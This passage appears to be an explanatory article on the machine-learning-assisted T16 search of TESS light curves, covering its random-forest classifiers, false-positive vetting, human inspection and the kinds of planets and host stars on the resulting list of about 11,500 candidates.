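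Roth and colleagues call the search "machine-learning-assisted" in their abstract. Roth described it to IFLScience as "a semi-automated pipeline that incorporates some machine learning", as quoted by Carpineti (2026) in *10,091 New Exoplanet Candidates Found In Largest Single Discovery Yet*. That description is fair because people chose the measurements, the training examples and the threshold, and looked at every candidate on the final list.

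### Thirty numbers for each light curve

The Box Least Squares fits produced 87 numbers for each light curve. Roth and colleagues removed those they didn't expect to help, including the star's magnitude, the noise estimates and the period itself, and added the star's temperature and luminosity where available. This left 53 measurements. They trained a forest on these, ranked the measurements by importance, and trained it again on the top 30. Using fewer measurements reduced overfitting, in which a classifier learns chance patterns in its training examples that don't recur in new data.

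The team trained two classifiers, one for stars of all magnitudes and one for faint stars. Their lists of 30 measurements have 25 in common. Most of the measurements describe one of the following:

- the strength of the dip at the period CETRA found, and at half, twice and three times that period
- how well an upside-down transit fits the data, since noise and pulsating stars brighten as well as dim
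- the depth of the dip, and its duration as a fraction of the orbit
- how much of the signal comes from a single transit, which helps to expose one-off glitches
- the strength of any smooth, wave-like variation
- the star's temperature and luminosity

The last two matter because giant stars are a common source of false positives. Together they determine a star's size:

star's radius = √L ÷ (T ÷ 5,772)²

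Here the radius and luminosity *L* are in units of the Sun's, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. A star 50 times as luminous as the Sun, at 4,800 K, has ten times the Sun's radius. If it dims by 1%, the object crossing it is as big as the Sun, so it can't be a planet. No one wrote this formula into the classifiers, but a tree can approximate it by splitting the data on temperature and luminosity in turn.

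The most important measurement for both classifiers was the signal-to-pink-noise at CETRA's period. The signal-to-pink-noise at the related periods and the "signal residue", another measure of how well the box fits, came next. The exact order doesn't mean much, because a forest divides importance among measurements that overlap. In the classifier for all magnitudes, 12 of the 30 measurements are the strength of the signal, expressed in three ways at four periods.

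The classifiers rely heavily on signal strength, so they work best for planets with deep and frequent transits. Roth and colleagues note that the classifiers are more likely to mislabel planets on long orbits. They also receive no images or information about neighbouring stars, so they cannot directly detect a blend.

### Two classifiers and their training examples

Roth and colleagues first tried a single classifier, but it worked less well beyond about magnitude 14.5, where the noise is different and known planets are scarce. They therefore trained a base classifier on the full range of brightness, with most of its examples brighter than magnitude 14.5, and a faint-star classifier only on stars fainter than that. Each had about 23,000 training examples:

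| Training examples | Base classifier | Faint-star classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 9,342 | 5,940 |
| Eclipsing binaries, real | 6,395 | 1,160 |
| Eclipsing binaries, simulated | 2,309 | 7,298 |
| Transits, real | 3,632 | 91 |
| Transits, simulated | 1,456 | 8,517 |

The examples with no signal are light curves picked at random. A few probably contain undiscovered planets or binaries, but too few to matter. The real binaries come from published catalogues of TESS eclipsing binaries, and the real transits come from the official list of TESS candidates. The team used a binary or a transit only if CETRA had found its period to within 1%.

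The T16 search made its simulated examples by adding artificial dips to randomly chosen light curves. The simulated planets had the sizes and periods of known TESS candidates and circular orbits, and their stars all darkened towards the edge by the same amount. Each simulated binary paired the target star, using its catalogued properties, with a companion 0.2 to 1.5 times its mass.

*A search for transiting planets around FGKM dwarfs and sub-giants* (2020), which reports an earlier TESS search with a random forest, describes the difficulty of deciding which planets and which kinds of false positive to include in training. The T16 training set illustrates this difficulty because its "real transits" are candidates, not all of which are planets. If about 15% of them are false positives or likely binaries, as in Hartman and colleagues' sample, the forests learned to accept those too. A high transit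 probability therefore means that a signal resembles those astronomers have listed as candidates, not necessarily that it comes from a planet.

The simulations also omit the harder cases, in which a binary is blended with a brighter star, because the target star in each simulated binary is itself one of the eclipsing pair. The catalogues of real binaries may include some of these blends.

### How well did the classifiers score?

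Roth and colleagues held back a random 20% of the examples for testing. The results for the transits were:

| Label given to a transit | Base classifier | Faint-star classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Transit (correct) | 87% | 93% |
| No signal | 5.7% | 5% |
| Eclipsing binary | 7.1% | 1.6% |

The percentage of real transits that a classifier labels correctly is its recall. Recall alone is a poor measure, because a classifier could reach 100% by labelling everything a transit. It has to be read alongside precision, which is the share of light curves labelled as transits that really are transits. The F1 score combines the two:

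F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. A classifier with 100% recall and 1% precision has an F1 of 0.02, although the ordinary average is about 50%. With a recall of 87%, a precision of 95% would give an F1 of 0.91. Roth and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 averaged over the three classes, weighted by the number of examples in each.

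They also report an area under the curve of 0.98 for transits. This means that a random transit from the test set has a 98% chance of getting a higher transit probability than a random non-transit light curve.

The faint-star classifier scored better than the base classifier, but its score comes almost entirely from simulations. Only 91 of its 8,608 transit examples are real, so a random fifth of them would include about 18 real transits and 1,700 simulated ones. Mislabelling all 18 would have changed its recall by about one percentage point. The 93% score is therefore good evidence that the classifier recognises the team's simulated planets around faint stars, but hardly any evidence that it recognises real ones, which make up most of what the search was meant to find.

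Simulated transits are probably easier to recognise than those of known candidates. They have clean shapes, and all of them are planetary transits, whereas some known candidates are actually binary stars. This may be why the faint-star classifier labelled so few of its transits as binaries. Roth and colleagues don't specify when they added the simulated transits to the light curves. If they did so after cleaning the light curves, the simulated transits also lack the distortion that cleaning causes in real ones.

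The base classifier's score is more reliable, since 71% of its transit examples are real. But those 3,632 light curves come from only 2,095 candidates, because TESS observed some stars in several sectors. If the team split the examples by light curve rather than by star, some candidates were in both the training set and the test set, which would make the score a little too high.

CETRA recovered 1,629 known candidates with a signal-to-pink-noise ratio above 10, the minimum the team later required. Roth and colleagues' figures imply that the forests rejected only 57 of these, or 3.5%. Most of the 1,629 were probably among the training examples, so this isn't an independent test either, but it does suggest that the forests lose few strong signals of the kinds astronomers already know.

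### Why a 1% error rate is too high

A classifier can do very well on a test set and still be wrong about most of the transits it reports in a real search, because transits are much rarer there. Transits make up 37% of the faint-star classifier's training examples, but only roughly one in several thousand stars has a detectable transit. Lastovka and colleagues found 262 candidates among 639,736 stars with at least four sectors of data each, or one in about 2,400. In a talk for NASA's ExoExplorers programme, Kunimoto gave round figures of about 200 candidates from a search of a million stars brighter than magnitude 13.5, or one in 5,000.

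Suppose that one T16 light curve in 5,000 contains a detectable transit, which gives about 16,700 light curves with transits and 83.7 million without. Suppose also that the classifiers label 90% of the transits correctly, which is between their two test scores, and mislabel 1% of the other light curves as transits. The 1% is an assumption, as Roth and colleagues give no such rate in their text.

The classifiers would then flag about 15,000 light curves correctly and 837,000 wrongly. Fewer than one in 50 of the flagged light curves would contain a transit. In general, if *p* is the fraction of light curves with a transit, *r* is the recall and *f* is the fraction of other light curves that the classifier mislabels, then:

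precision = rp ÷ [rp + f (1 − p)]

When *p* is tiny, nearly everything depends on *f*:

| Other light curves mislabelled as transits (assumed) | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 837,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 83,700 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 8,370 | 64% |

On the faint-star training set, a classifier with the same 90% recall and 1% error rate would have a precision of 98% and an F1 score for transits of 0.94. On the sky, its F1 score would be 0.03.

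The true error rate may well be below 1%, because in most empty light curves even the best dip is weak and easy to reject. But the test set is too small to measure the very low error rates that matter in a search this large. It contains a fifth of the base classifier's no-signal examples, or about 1,870 light curves. One mistake among them would be an error rate of 0.05%, or 45,000 wrong flags in the full search. Even with no mistakes, the true rate could be as high as 0.16% at 95% confidence, or 134,000 wrong flags.

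The same problem affects the threshold of 0.5. The team weighted the training examples so that the three classes counted equally, but transits are much rarer on the sky. A signal that scores above 0.5 is therefore not always more likely than not to be a transit, although Roth and colleagues call the threshold intuitive on the grounds that it would be. If a light curve scores 0.5 for a transit and 0.5 for no signal, and the scores are accurate, its measurements are equally typical of both classes. Its chance of containing a transit is then still about one in 5,000. The chance is much higher if the other 0.5 went to an eclipsing binary, because binaries are far rarer than empty light curves.

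The team inspected around 1,500 light curves from several sectors, compared their judgements with the classifiers' scores, and found that a cutoff score of 0.5 gave a good balance between letting in false signals and losing real ones. A random 1,500 would probably contain no transits, so they presumably looked mainly at light curves that already had high scores. Such a sample is much more useful for estimating how many false signals get through than for estimating how many planets the classifiers reject.

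The threshold makes more sense as the first filter in a series. After further automatic checks, including another random forest, about 50,000 signals (0.06% of the light curves) remained for people to inspect.

An earlier search shows that a classifier's results on real stars can differ greatly from its test results. *A search for planetary transits* (Montalto 2022) also used a random forest on TESS images. In tests, the forest wrongly flagged 2.3% to 3.7% of the examples without planets, depending on the aperture size. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 32,000 to 52,000 of the 1,407,969 stars in the search. It actually flagged 110,712 stars, of which only 1,160 (about one in 95) made the final list.

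Part of the excess may come from searching some stars in more than one aperture, which gives each of them several chances to be wrongly flagged. Instrument faults also contributed. Montalto had trained the forest on simulated planets, binaries and pulsating stars, but not on faults. Many of the false signals had periods near 27 days, the length of a TESS sector, or near half that.

The T16 classifiers had some protection against this because their no-signal examples were real light curves, in which common faults would be well represented. However, a fault that affects one light curve in 50,000 would most likely be missing from the base classifier's 9,342 no-signal examples but would appear about 1,700 times in the full search.

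## How were false signals removed, and what did people do?

The first-stage classifiers processed each light curve separately, so they couldn't identify blends or detect when hundreds of other stars on the same detector had dimmed at the same moment. Roth and colleagues added a series of checks, most of which each targeted one kind of false signal, and then inspected the remaining signals by eye.

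### What imitates a planet

Eclipsing binaries cause most of the false signals. Two ordinary stars can produce a shallow, planet-like dip if one only grazes the edge of the other as seen from Earth, or if the star in front is a small red dwarf. *Preparing for the Early eVolution Explorer* (2026), which forecasts the false positives of another transit survey, describes a typical case: a roughly Sun-like star with a red dwarf on a short orbit, with about the same size ratio as a star and a hot Jupiter.

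Light from a third star can make eclipses look shallower than they are. The third star may belong to the same system, called a hierarchical triple, or be an unrelated star in nearly the same direction. *The Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite* (2015), a forecast made before the launch, included both kinds. In its simulations, false positives were even more concentrated towards the plane of the Galaxy than planets were.

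A real planet can cause a false positive if it transits a neighbour of the target star. The dip can appear in the target's light curve, and the candidate is then listed with the wrong host star and the wrong planet size.

In TESS images, light from two stars can mix even when they aren't very close together. Zasche (2026), in *Large fraction of blends from Rowan et al. (2023)*, re-examined 225 stars that other astronomers had listed as possible systems of two eclipsing pairs. In 76 of them (a third), the eclipses came from two separate binaries whose light had mixed. The two binaries were typically dozens of arcseconds apart, with the widest separations spanning several TESS pixels. Zasche blames the large pixels and a failure to check other catalogues.

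TESS itself causes some of the dips in its data. It stops observing for about three hours at the end of each 13.7-day orbit to send data to Earth, and it resets its reaction wheels every 2.5 days. Scattered light from the Earth and Moon adds noise at the start of each orbit. *LEO-Vetter* (Kunimoto, Bryson and colleagues, 2025), which describes an automatic vetting program for TESS, lists these among the common causes of false alarms, along with pulsating stars and starspots. A glitch that recurs once per orbit can look like a planet with a period of 13.7 days.

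### The automatic checks

The team first removed copies of the same signal in neighbouring stars. For each detector in each sector, the software linked any two stars that lay within two arcminutes (about six pixels) of each other and dimmed with matching periods at matching times. It included stars that the classifiers had labelled as eclipsing binaries, so it could identify shallower copies of their eclipses in nearby stars. From each linked group, the software kept only the star with the strongest signal.

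Picking the strongest signal usually picks the right star, provided that strength is measured by signal-to-noise ratio. A faint star beside a bright binary can show an exaggerated dip, but its noise is exaggerated by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't rise. The check fails if the true source isn't in the group being compared. A binary fainter than magnitude 16 has no T16 light curve, and one just across the edge of a detector falls into a different batch. The software may then keep the strongest copy of the binary's signal.

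The software then discarded every signal with a signal-to-pink-noise ratio below 10. Kunimoto and colleagues give a standard formula for the noise on the average depth of a candidate's transits:

σ = √(σ_w² ÷ n + σ_r² ÷ N)

Here *σ_w* is the random noise on one reading, *n* is the number of readings taken during transits, *σ_r* is the slow, correlated noise, and *N* is the number of transits. Taking more readings during the same transit averages out the random noise but not the correlated noise, because readings close together in time are all off by a similar amount. Only more transits reduce the correlated noise. TIC 183374187 b, the planet the team confirmed, has about 43 readings spread over five transits. With random noise alone, its 0.9% dip would have a ratio of about 18. Adding correlated noise of 0.1%, a figure chosen for illustration, lowers the ratio to 13.

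A limit of 10 is strict. LEO-Vetter, which defines noise the same way, sets its limit at 6.2. In the T16 search, CETRA found the right period for 2,095 official candidates with first-year light curves, but 466 of them fell below 10.

Next the team looked for periods that turned up too often on one detector. Where too many candidates shared a period and also dimmed at similar times, the team removed them as instrument faults. A shared period alone could be real, since hot Jupiters cluster at periods of three to five days, but nothing synchronizes the transits of planets around unrelated stars.

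Lastovka and colleagues dealt with the same problem before their search rather than after it. They ran a trial search on about 10,000 light curves from each sector, counted how many dips fell on each time stamp, and masked the time stamps with unusually high counts. This removed 5% to 15% of the data in a sector. A real planet can still be detected with a few readings missing, whereas the T16 method discards any planet whose period and timing match those of a fault.

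The software then fitted a model transit to each remaining light curve, estimated the object's radius, and rejected anything above 2.5 times Jupiter's radius. Planets even 1.5 to 2 times as wide as Jupiter are rare, but the team chose a generous limit because people would remove more of the oversized objects later. The quick fit also often failed and gave too small a radius, which could let a star through. Even a correct fit wouldn't catch every star, because 2.5 Jupiter radii is about a quarter of the Sun's radius, and many red dwarfs are smaller than that. The test therefore removes pairs of similar stars but lets through a Sun-like star with a small red dwarf companion.

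Finally, the software checked the images to see which star had dimmed. It cut out a square of 25 by 25 pixels around each target and subtracted the average image outside the transits from the average image during them. A dark spot in the middle of the result meant that the target had dimmed. The team rejected the candidate if the spot was off to one side, because a neighbour had dimmed instead. A shallow transit of a faint star may not show up in the images, so candidates stayed on the list when the software found no spot. The weakest signals could therefore pass without evidence that they came from the target.

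Tests of this kind miss many blends. Dallas, Mullally and colleagues (2026), in *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars*, measured how many using stars that NASA's Kepler telescope had observed earlier. Kepler's pixels are 4 arcseconds wide, compared with 21 for TESS, so it could locate the source of a dip much more precisely. In 281 cases, Kepler had shown that the dip came from somewhere other than the target. A centring test on the TESS images caught 162 of these, or 58%. The test caught 67% for stars of magnitude 13.5 or brighter and 55% for fainter ones.

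Roth and colleagues used different software, so their rate may be higher or lower, but their data had the same large pixels. Dallas and colleagues also found that most of the false offsets were smaller than 0.2 pixels, or about four arcseconds, and advise against trusting offsets that small. The stars in a hierarchical triple are nearly always closer together than that, so a centring test can't reveal them.

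### A second random forest

The signals that passed all these checks went to another random forest, designed to imitate the team's judgement. The team had labelled about 4,500 candidates by eye. They left blends out of the training examples because a person recognises a blend from the images, but the forest receives only the measurements that the first-stage classifiers used. The forest classified the other signals as transit-like or not transit-like.

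The team kept every signal with a transit probability of at least 0.2, even if it had a 75% chance of being false according to the forest. A low threshold makes sense at this stage because a person would review every signal that was kept. A false signal would take a little time to reject, but a planet removed by the forest would be lost for good. In a test on the 20% of examples that the team had held back, the forest removed about half of the false positives and kept 98% of the transits.

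"Transits" here means signals that a person labelled as transits. If that person mistook an eclipsing binary for a transiting planet, the forest was scored as correct for keeping it. The 98% therefore measures the forest's agreement with the team, and gives little information about how many real planets it kept.

The forest still saved a lot of work. About 50,000 signals passed the automatic steps, and people later rejected most of them. If the forest did as well on the whole search as on the test examples, it would have started with around 86,000 signals and removed some 36,000 before anyone had to inspect them, including roughly 300 that a person would have accepted.

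The team skipped this step for candidates with a single transit. One of the forest's most useful measurements is the share of the signal that comes from one transit. For these candidates the share is always 100%, so the team inspected them all by eye instead.

### What a person looked at

Roth and colleagues write that software doesn't yet match people on borderline cases and weak signals. They produced a page with 12 panels for each of the 50,000 signals, and a person judged the signal from that page. At 30 seconds a page, reviewing them all would take more than 400 hours.

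| On the page | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Light curve folded at the reported period, with a close-up of the dip | A ragged or V-shaped dip instead of a flat-bottomed one |
| The whole light curve, with the expected transit times marked | Dips that line up with gaps or glitches, or a signal that comes mostly from one bad stretch |
| Light curve folded at twice the period | Dips that alternate between deep and shallow |
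| Two plots of how well other periods fit | A wrong period, or no clear period at all |
| A search for sine waves, and the light curve folded at the strongest one | Pulsations and starspots |
| The star's temperature and luminosity | A giant star, which would make the object too big to be a planet |
| The fitted transit and the object's radius | An object too big to be a planet, or a fit that failed |
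| Image of the change during transit, beside an ordinary image | A neighbour that dims instead of the target |

Folding the light curve at twice the detected period shows a binary star's two eclipses half a cycle apart, so a vetter can compare their depths.

How different the eclipses must be depends on the strength of the signal. If all the transits together give a signal-to-noise ratio of *S*, each half of them gives *S*/√2, and the uncertainty on the difference between the two depths is 2/*S* of the average depth. A difference has to be about three times its uncertainty to be convincing, so:

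smallest convincing difference ≈ (6 ÷ S) × average depth

The two eclipses have to differ by 15% of their average depth at a ratio of 40, and by 60% at the search's minimum of 10 (for example, depths of 1.3% and 0.7%). At that minimum, a binary with eclipse depths of 1.1% and 0.9% would look like a planet even to the most careful vetter.

The length of the dip is another clue. For a circular orbit, the longest a small planet can take to cross its star is

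T = (3P ÷ π²Gρ)^(1/3)

where *P* is the period, *G* is the gravitational constant and *ρ* is the average density of the star. For TIC 183374187 b this gives 4.4 hours, and the measured duration is 4.35 hours. A giant star with a thousandth of that density would have transits up to ten times as long. A dip that lasts much longer than the formula allows usually comes from a binary or a blend. The team set no fixed limit, because the densities of many stars are uncertain and a planet on an elongated orbit can cross its star more slowly.

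The panels showing subtracted images take practice to read, because bright stars leave a speckled pattern even when they haven't varied, and the detectors add vertical stripes. The vetter had to ignore both and look for a compact dark spot on the target. When the automatic fit had failed, the vetter also estimated the object's radius by eye and generally rejected anything above 2.4 Jupiter radii.

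Each page also listed any Gaia measurements of the star. One measures how well the star's motion across the sky fits that of a single star. A poor fit can be a sign of a hidden companion, including in the kind of triple system that the images can't reveal. Gaia's radial velocities can also reveal a binary, but mostly for brighter stars.

At least one person inspected every candidate on the T16 list. The official list of TESS candidates relied mainly on group vetting, with individual vetting to thin out the signals when there were too many. *The TESS Objects of Interest Catalog from the TESS Prime Mission* (2021) describes a rotating team of about 40 volunteers with extensive training from the TESS science office. A single vetter is more likely to make a mistake that nobody catches, and Kunimoto and colleagues point out that people get tired and judge the same evidence differently. Roth and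 colleagues had too many candidates to inspect each one very thoroughly, so they published the page for every candidate and urge astronomers to look at it before using telescope time.

### From 84 million light curves to 11,554 candidates

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Light curves searched | 83,717,159 |
| Signals left for people to inspect | about 50,000 |
| Signals left after inspection and removal of known eclipsing binaries | 13,880 |
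| Distinct sources | 11,554 |

After the automatic steps, people inspected the remaining signals, and the team then checked them against catalogues of known binaries. Together, these two steps removed about 72% of the signals. Any binary removed in the catalogue check had already been missed by both the software and a person. Roth and colleagues don't report how many such binaries they found, which would have helped in estimating how many uncatalogued binaries are still on the list.

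The difference between 13,880 and 11,554 comes from stars that produced the same kind of signal in more than one sector. For each of these stars, the team kept the sector with the highest signal-to-pink-noise ratio. They didn't analyse the sectors together, although they note that doing so might have removed some false positives. For example, comparing alternate dips over two sectors instead of one would reveal smaller differences in depth.

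### What happened to the known candidates

The official list of TESS candidates provides a test of the later checks. Among the official candidates with first-year light curves, the search found the right period and a strong enough signal for 1,629. The later checks removed 766 of these, or nearly half.

| Stage | Known candidates left (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Right period and signal-to-pink-noise above 10 | 1,630 |
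| After the first-stage classifiers | 1,570 |
| After the automatic checks | 940 |
| After human inspection | 860 |

(The published counts don't quite add up. Taking 766 from 1,629 leaves 863, but Roth and colleagues give 826 for the candidates that survived.)

The classifiers passed 709 of the 766 lost candidates, so the later steps caused 93% of the losses. People rejected 72 of those 709. The check for copies in neighbouring stars, the check for recurring periods and the limit on radius each removed roughly a third of the other 637. The radius limit removed surprisingly many, given how generous it is. Some of the objects it removed may be stars, but the unreliable fits could also have made some planets look too big.

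People rejected only about 8% of the known candidates that reached them, compared with 72% of all signals at that stage. This is only partly reassuring, because the TESS project's vetters had already removed the obvious failures from the known candidates, so the rest were bound to look better than the average T16 signal.

Losing a candidate is only a mistake if it was a planet. Astronomers have settled the status of about 500 of the known candidates on the two sides:

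| | Confirmed planets | Known false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the search | 169 | 76 |
| Lost by the search | 86 | 166 |

The search kept about two thirds of the confirmed planets and a little under a third of the false positives. Planets outnumber false positives by more than two to one among the candidates it kept, while false positives outnumber planets by almost two to one among those it lost. The top row includes some candidates for which the official list gives no first-year light curve, so the two rows aren't perfectly matched. The checks clearly separate planets from false positives, even though these false positives were difficult ones that had already passed the TESS project's own vetting. But a third of the planets is a large loss, and 76 of the false positives passed every check.

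These proportions can't be applied to the new candidates, most of which orbit fainter stars. Most official candidates orbit stars brighter than magnitude 13.5, while about 70% of the T16 candidates with repeated transits orbit stars fainter than that. Weaker signals make alternating depths harder to spot, and the centring test is less reliable. The mix of signals also differs, because nobody had already removed the easy false positives from the new ones. When Lastovka and colleagues ran LEO-Vetter on signals that matched T16 candidates in one part of the sky, it rejected most of them.

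Faint stars needn't bring many more false alarms than brighter ones, at least when the dips are deep relative to the noise. Dallas and colleagues searched the Kepler stars for signals with periods up to 12 days and dips more than seven times deeper than the scatter between readings. After automatic vetting, 80% of the remaining signals from stars fainter than magnitude 13.5 matched events that Kepler had detected, compared with 82% for brighter stars. But the Kepler events included eclipsing binaries, so these percentages don't show how many of the signals were planets. Many T16 candidates also have much shallower dips relative to their noise.

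To measure the losses among faint stars directly, Roth and colleagues would have to add artificial planets to the light curves and run them through the whole search. They haven't done this. They expect it to take substantially more computing time than the original six-month search, and someone would also have to inspect the artificial planets by eye.

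## What kinds of planets and stars are on the list?

Nearly all the candidates are the size of gas giants. Roth and colleagues fitted a radius to each of the 11,143 candidates with more than one transit, and sorted them like this:

| Class | Radius | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas giants | At least 0.5 times Jupiter's (5.6 times Earth's) | 97.7% | 10,890 |
| Neptune-sized | 3.9 to 5.6 times Earth's | 1.5% | 170 |
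| Sub-Neptunes | 2 to 3.9 times Earth's | 0.64% | 70 |
| Super-Earths | 1 to 2 times Earth's | 0.1% | 11 |

These names describe only size. The largest class ranges from well below Saturn's size to about 2.4 times Jupiter's radius, so it could include small stars and brown dwarfs, which are heavier than planets but too light to shine as stars.

The candidates' orbital periods range from half a day to 27 days. The most common are around 3.5 days, and 66 candidates have periods under a day.

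### How much of this comes from the method?

Hot Jupiters dominate the list but are rare in the Galaxy. *Demographics of Close-In TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars* (Cui, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that every 100 roughly Sun-like stars have, on average, 9.4 planets with 2 to 20 times Earth's radius and periods of up to 16 days, after correcting for planets that TESS would miss. Only 0.39 of those 9.4 are hot Jupiters, or about one in 24.

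The search reverses that ratio because it can detect big planets much farther away. A planet with twice the radius makes a dip four times as deep. If the noise comes only from counting starlight, it grows in proportion to the star's distance, so the bigger planet is detectable four times as far away, in 64 times the volume. In general:

searchable volume ∝ (planet's radius)⁶

By this rule, a Jupiter-sized planet is detectable in a volume of space about 2,700 times as large as that for a planet three times as wide as Earth. The real factor is still large, but it is smaller than this because faint stars have extra background noise and the Galaxy's disc is thin.

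A similar calculation works for the period. The chance of alignment falls as the period to the power of two thirds. The signal-to-noise ratio falls as its cube root, which makes the searchable volume inversely proportional to the period. Together these give:

chance of making the list ∝ 1 ÷ period^(5/3)

A giant planet with a ten-day period is about a sixth as likely to be on the list as the same planet with a 3.5-day period. Beyond 13.5 days, the chance drops even faster because the planet may transit only once in a sector.

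The search method can explain why the list has fewer candidates with periods longer than 3.5 days, but not why it also has fewer with shorter periods. A planet with a one-day period should be about eight times easier to find than one with a 3.5-day period, yet the list has very few, probably because such planets are rare. Radial-velocity surveys, which have different biases, also found that hot Jupiters are concentrated at periods of three to five days, and Roth and colleagues call the match encouraging.

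The list provides almost no evidence of how common Earth-like planets are around Sun-like stars. Only about one in 200 such planets would pass in front of its star as seen from here, and a 27-day TESS observing sector would catch a transit for only one in 14 of those. At magnitude 14, the dip in the star's light would also be nearly 60 times too shallow to pass the search's limit.

The list includes 11 possible super-Earths. A planet 1.5 times as wide as Earth blocks only 0.02% of the light from a star like the Sun, but nearly 0.5% of the light from a star a fifth as wide. The search can detect planets of this size only around small or unusually bright stars.

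Searches that use more data per star can find smaller planets. *COUNTESS I* (2026) covers a northern patch of sky that TESS watches continuously for months. Nearly all of its new candidates were sub-Neptunes, and one slightly larger than Neptune has a period of about 35 days. Lastovka and colleagues, who had at least four sectors of data for every star, found a candidate slightly smaller than Earth around a star an eighth as wide as the Sun.

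### The host stars

Astronomers sort stars by temperature into types, and the Sun is a G star. Of the T16 candidates, 33.5% orbit G stars, 37.3% orbit the slightly cooler K stars, and 18.2% orbit the slightly hotter F stars. Another 3.5% orbit the still hotter A and B stars. About 580 candidates, or 5.2%, orbit M dwarfs, the coolest and smallest of these stars.

5.2% is a small share for M dwarfs, which are the most common stars in the Galaxy. They are dim, so a search that stops at magnitude 16 reaches only the nearer ones. Giant planets are also rarer around them. In *Searching for GEMS*, Glusman, Cañas and colleagues (2025) put the frequency at 0.065% for periods of one to five days, about a sixth of the hot Jupiter rate that Cui and colleagues found around Sun-like stars.

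The most surprising group is the 737 hosts with very little metal, which to astronomers means any element heavier than helium. Their listed metallicity is below −1 on a logarithmic scale, or less than a tenth of the Sun's. Roth and colleagues suggest that these stars could belong to old populations in the Galaxy's thick disk or its halo. (The thick disk is an older, puffier layer of stars than the thin disk that contains the Sun, and the halo surrounds both.)

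The metallicities come from an automatic analysis of Gaia's low-resolution spectra. The Gaia team describes this analysis in *Gaia Data Release 3* (2022) and warns that large systematic errors reduce its metallicities to "qualitative information". A companion paper with the same main title, also from 2022, found them typically too low by 0.2, so a star typically has about 60% more metal than listed.

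Bashi, Kunimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Exoplanets in ancient stellar populations*, report a hot Jupiter candidate whose star has a metallicity of −0.93, and say this would be the lowest for any known hot Jupiter host if the planet is confirmed. Any hot Jupiters among the T16 list's 737 would have stars with even lower metallicities, if the listed values are right. It is also hard to believe that a single year of data contains hundreds of such planets. Many of these stars probably have more metal than listed, and many of the candidates are probably not planets.

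### Bright candidates that never became TOIs

About 70% of the candidates orbit stars fainter than magnitude 13.5, which few people had searched. The other 3,338 orbit brighter stars, like those covered by the official searches. TESS pipelines had flagged the vast majority of these 3,338 as threshold crossing events (possible transit signals), but 2,479 never became TESS Objects of Interest (TOIs). The project's records don't explicitly reject most of those 2,479.

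Roth and colleagues offer two explanations. Other searches may have missed real planets in crowded fields, where difference imaging works best. In support, they note that their bright candidates cluster slightly more towards the Galaxy's central bulge than the known candidates they recovered. Alternatively, the TESS project may have passed over the candidates for good reason, based on later data or follow-up observations that the T16 team didn't use.

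The clustering is weak evidence for the first explanation, because crowded fields also contain more blended eclipsing binaries. The official pipelines had detected a dip in the brightness of most of these stars, so crowding can't have hidden the signals completely, although it may have made them look worse.

People may also never have looked at many of them, so a missing fail mark doesn't mean that an expert checked the signal and found no problem. Kunimoto and colleagues wrote that relying on manual inspection had left millions of potential signals unvetted. When they extended the vetting to fainter stars, people inspected only the signals that had passed automatic tests.

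These 2,479 candidates are a good place to start checking because their stars are relatively bright and TESS has observed much of the sky again since the first year. If a candidate's dips don't recur on schedule in the later data, astronomers can remove it from the list without new observations.

### What can a single transit tell us?

The catalogue gives only an approximate time, depth and duration for the 411 candidates with a single transit. Roth and colleagues describe these candidates as a starting point for searches across several sectors, which could reveal giant planets on longer orbits.

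If a star dims once in the middle of a sector and TESS records a matching dip 720 days later, the period must be 720 days divided by a whole number. The period can't be shorter than about 13.5 days, or a second transit would have appeared in the first sector, but that still leaves 53 possibilities.

The transit's duration narrows down the possible periods. A planet on a circular orbit with a period of one year takes at most 13 hours to cross a star like the Sun, and this maximum is proportional to the cube root of the period. A 6.5-hour transit therefore implies a period of at least 46 days, which leaves 15 possibilities. Observations from other sectors rule out any of these periods for which a transit was due but the star didn't dim.

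Planets on these longer orbits could show how hot Jupiters form. Some warm Jupiters, with periods of 10 to 100 days, may be hot Jupiters in the making. If a planet has a very elongated orbit, tides can shrink it into a circle while roughly conserving its angular momentum:

final radius = a (1 − e²)

Here *a* is half the long axis of the original orbit, and *e* is its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a very elongated orbit. Around a star like the Sun, a planet with a 92-day period and an eccentricity of 0.9 would end up with a period of just under eight days. But many warm Jupiters aren't moving closer to their stars. *TS23/McDonald and FIES/NOT strike again* (2026) reports two new ones, and neither has an orbit that would turn it into a hot Jupiter.

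Single dips are also the easiest to confuse with instrument faults, since there is no second transit to compare. If later data show no matching dip, the candidate may be a fault or may have a long period.

### What could astronomers learn from a cleaned list?

Astronomers are still unsure how hot Jupiters got so close to their stars. *Companions of Hot Jupiters* (2026) describes three possibilities. The planet may have formed where it is now, but that would require an unusually massive disc of gas and dust. It may have formed farther out and drifted inward through the disc. Or the gravity of other bodies may have thrown it onto an elongated orbit, which tides then shrank. The paper concludes that the last two together probably account for most hot Jupiters.

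Timing could help to tell these origins apart. According to *Planet Across Space and Time (PAST). VII* (2025), a planet that formed in place or drifted through the disc must have been in its close orbit within about 10 million years, before the gas dispersed, while some elongated orbits take billions of years to develop. *Most Hot Jupiters Were Cool Giant Planets for More Than 1 Gyr* (2026) argues that most arrived late.

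Hot Jupiters rarely have small planets nearby, but this evidence is harder to interpret. Astronomers have usually taken it as a sign that a giant on an elongated orbit scattered its neighbours. Radzom, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hot Jupiters' Isolation Is Not Unique to High-Eccentricity Tidal Migration*, simulated giants that emerged from the disc among several smaller planets, without scattering them, and many of these giants would look just as isolated today.

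A large sample could show how the frequency of hot Jupiters changes with the age of their stars. In January 2026, the NASA Exoplanet Archive listed 446 confirmed transiting hot Jupiters around stars of roughly the Sun's temperature (DiTomasso, Yee and colleagues 2026, *A Sample of Thick-Disk Stars Hosting Hot Jupiters*). If only a tenth of the T16 giants are real, that is still about 1,100 planets. The list would help less with the shapes and tilts of orbits, because measuring them usually takes spectra, which are difficult to get for faint stars.

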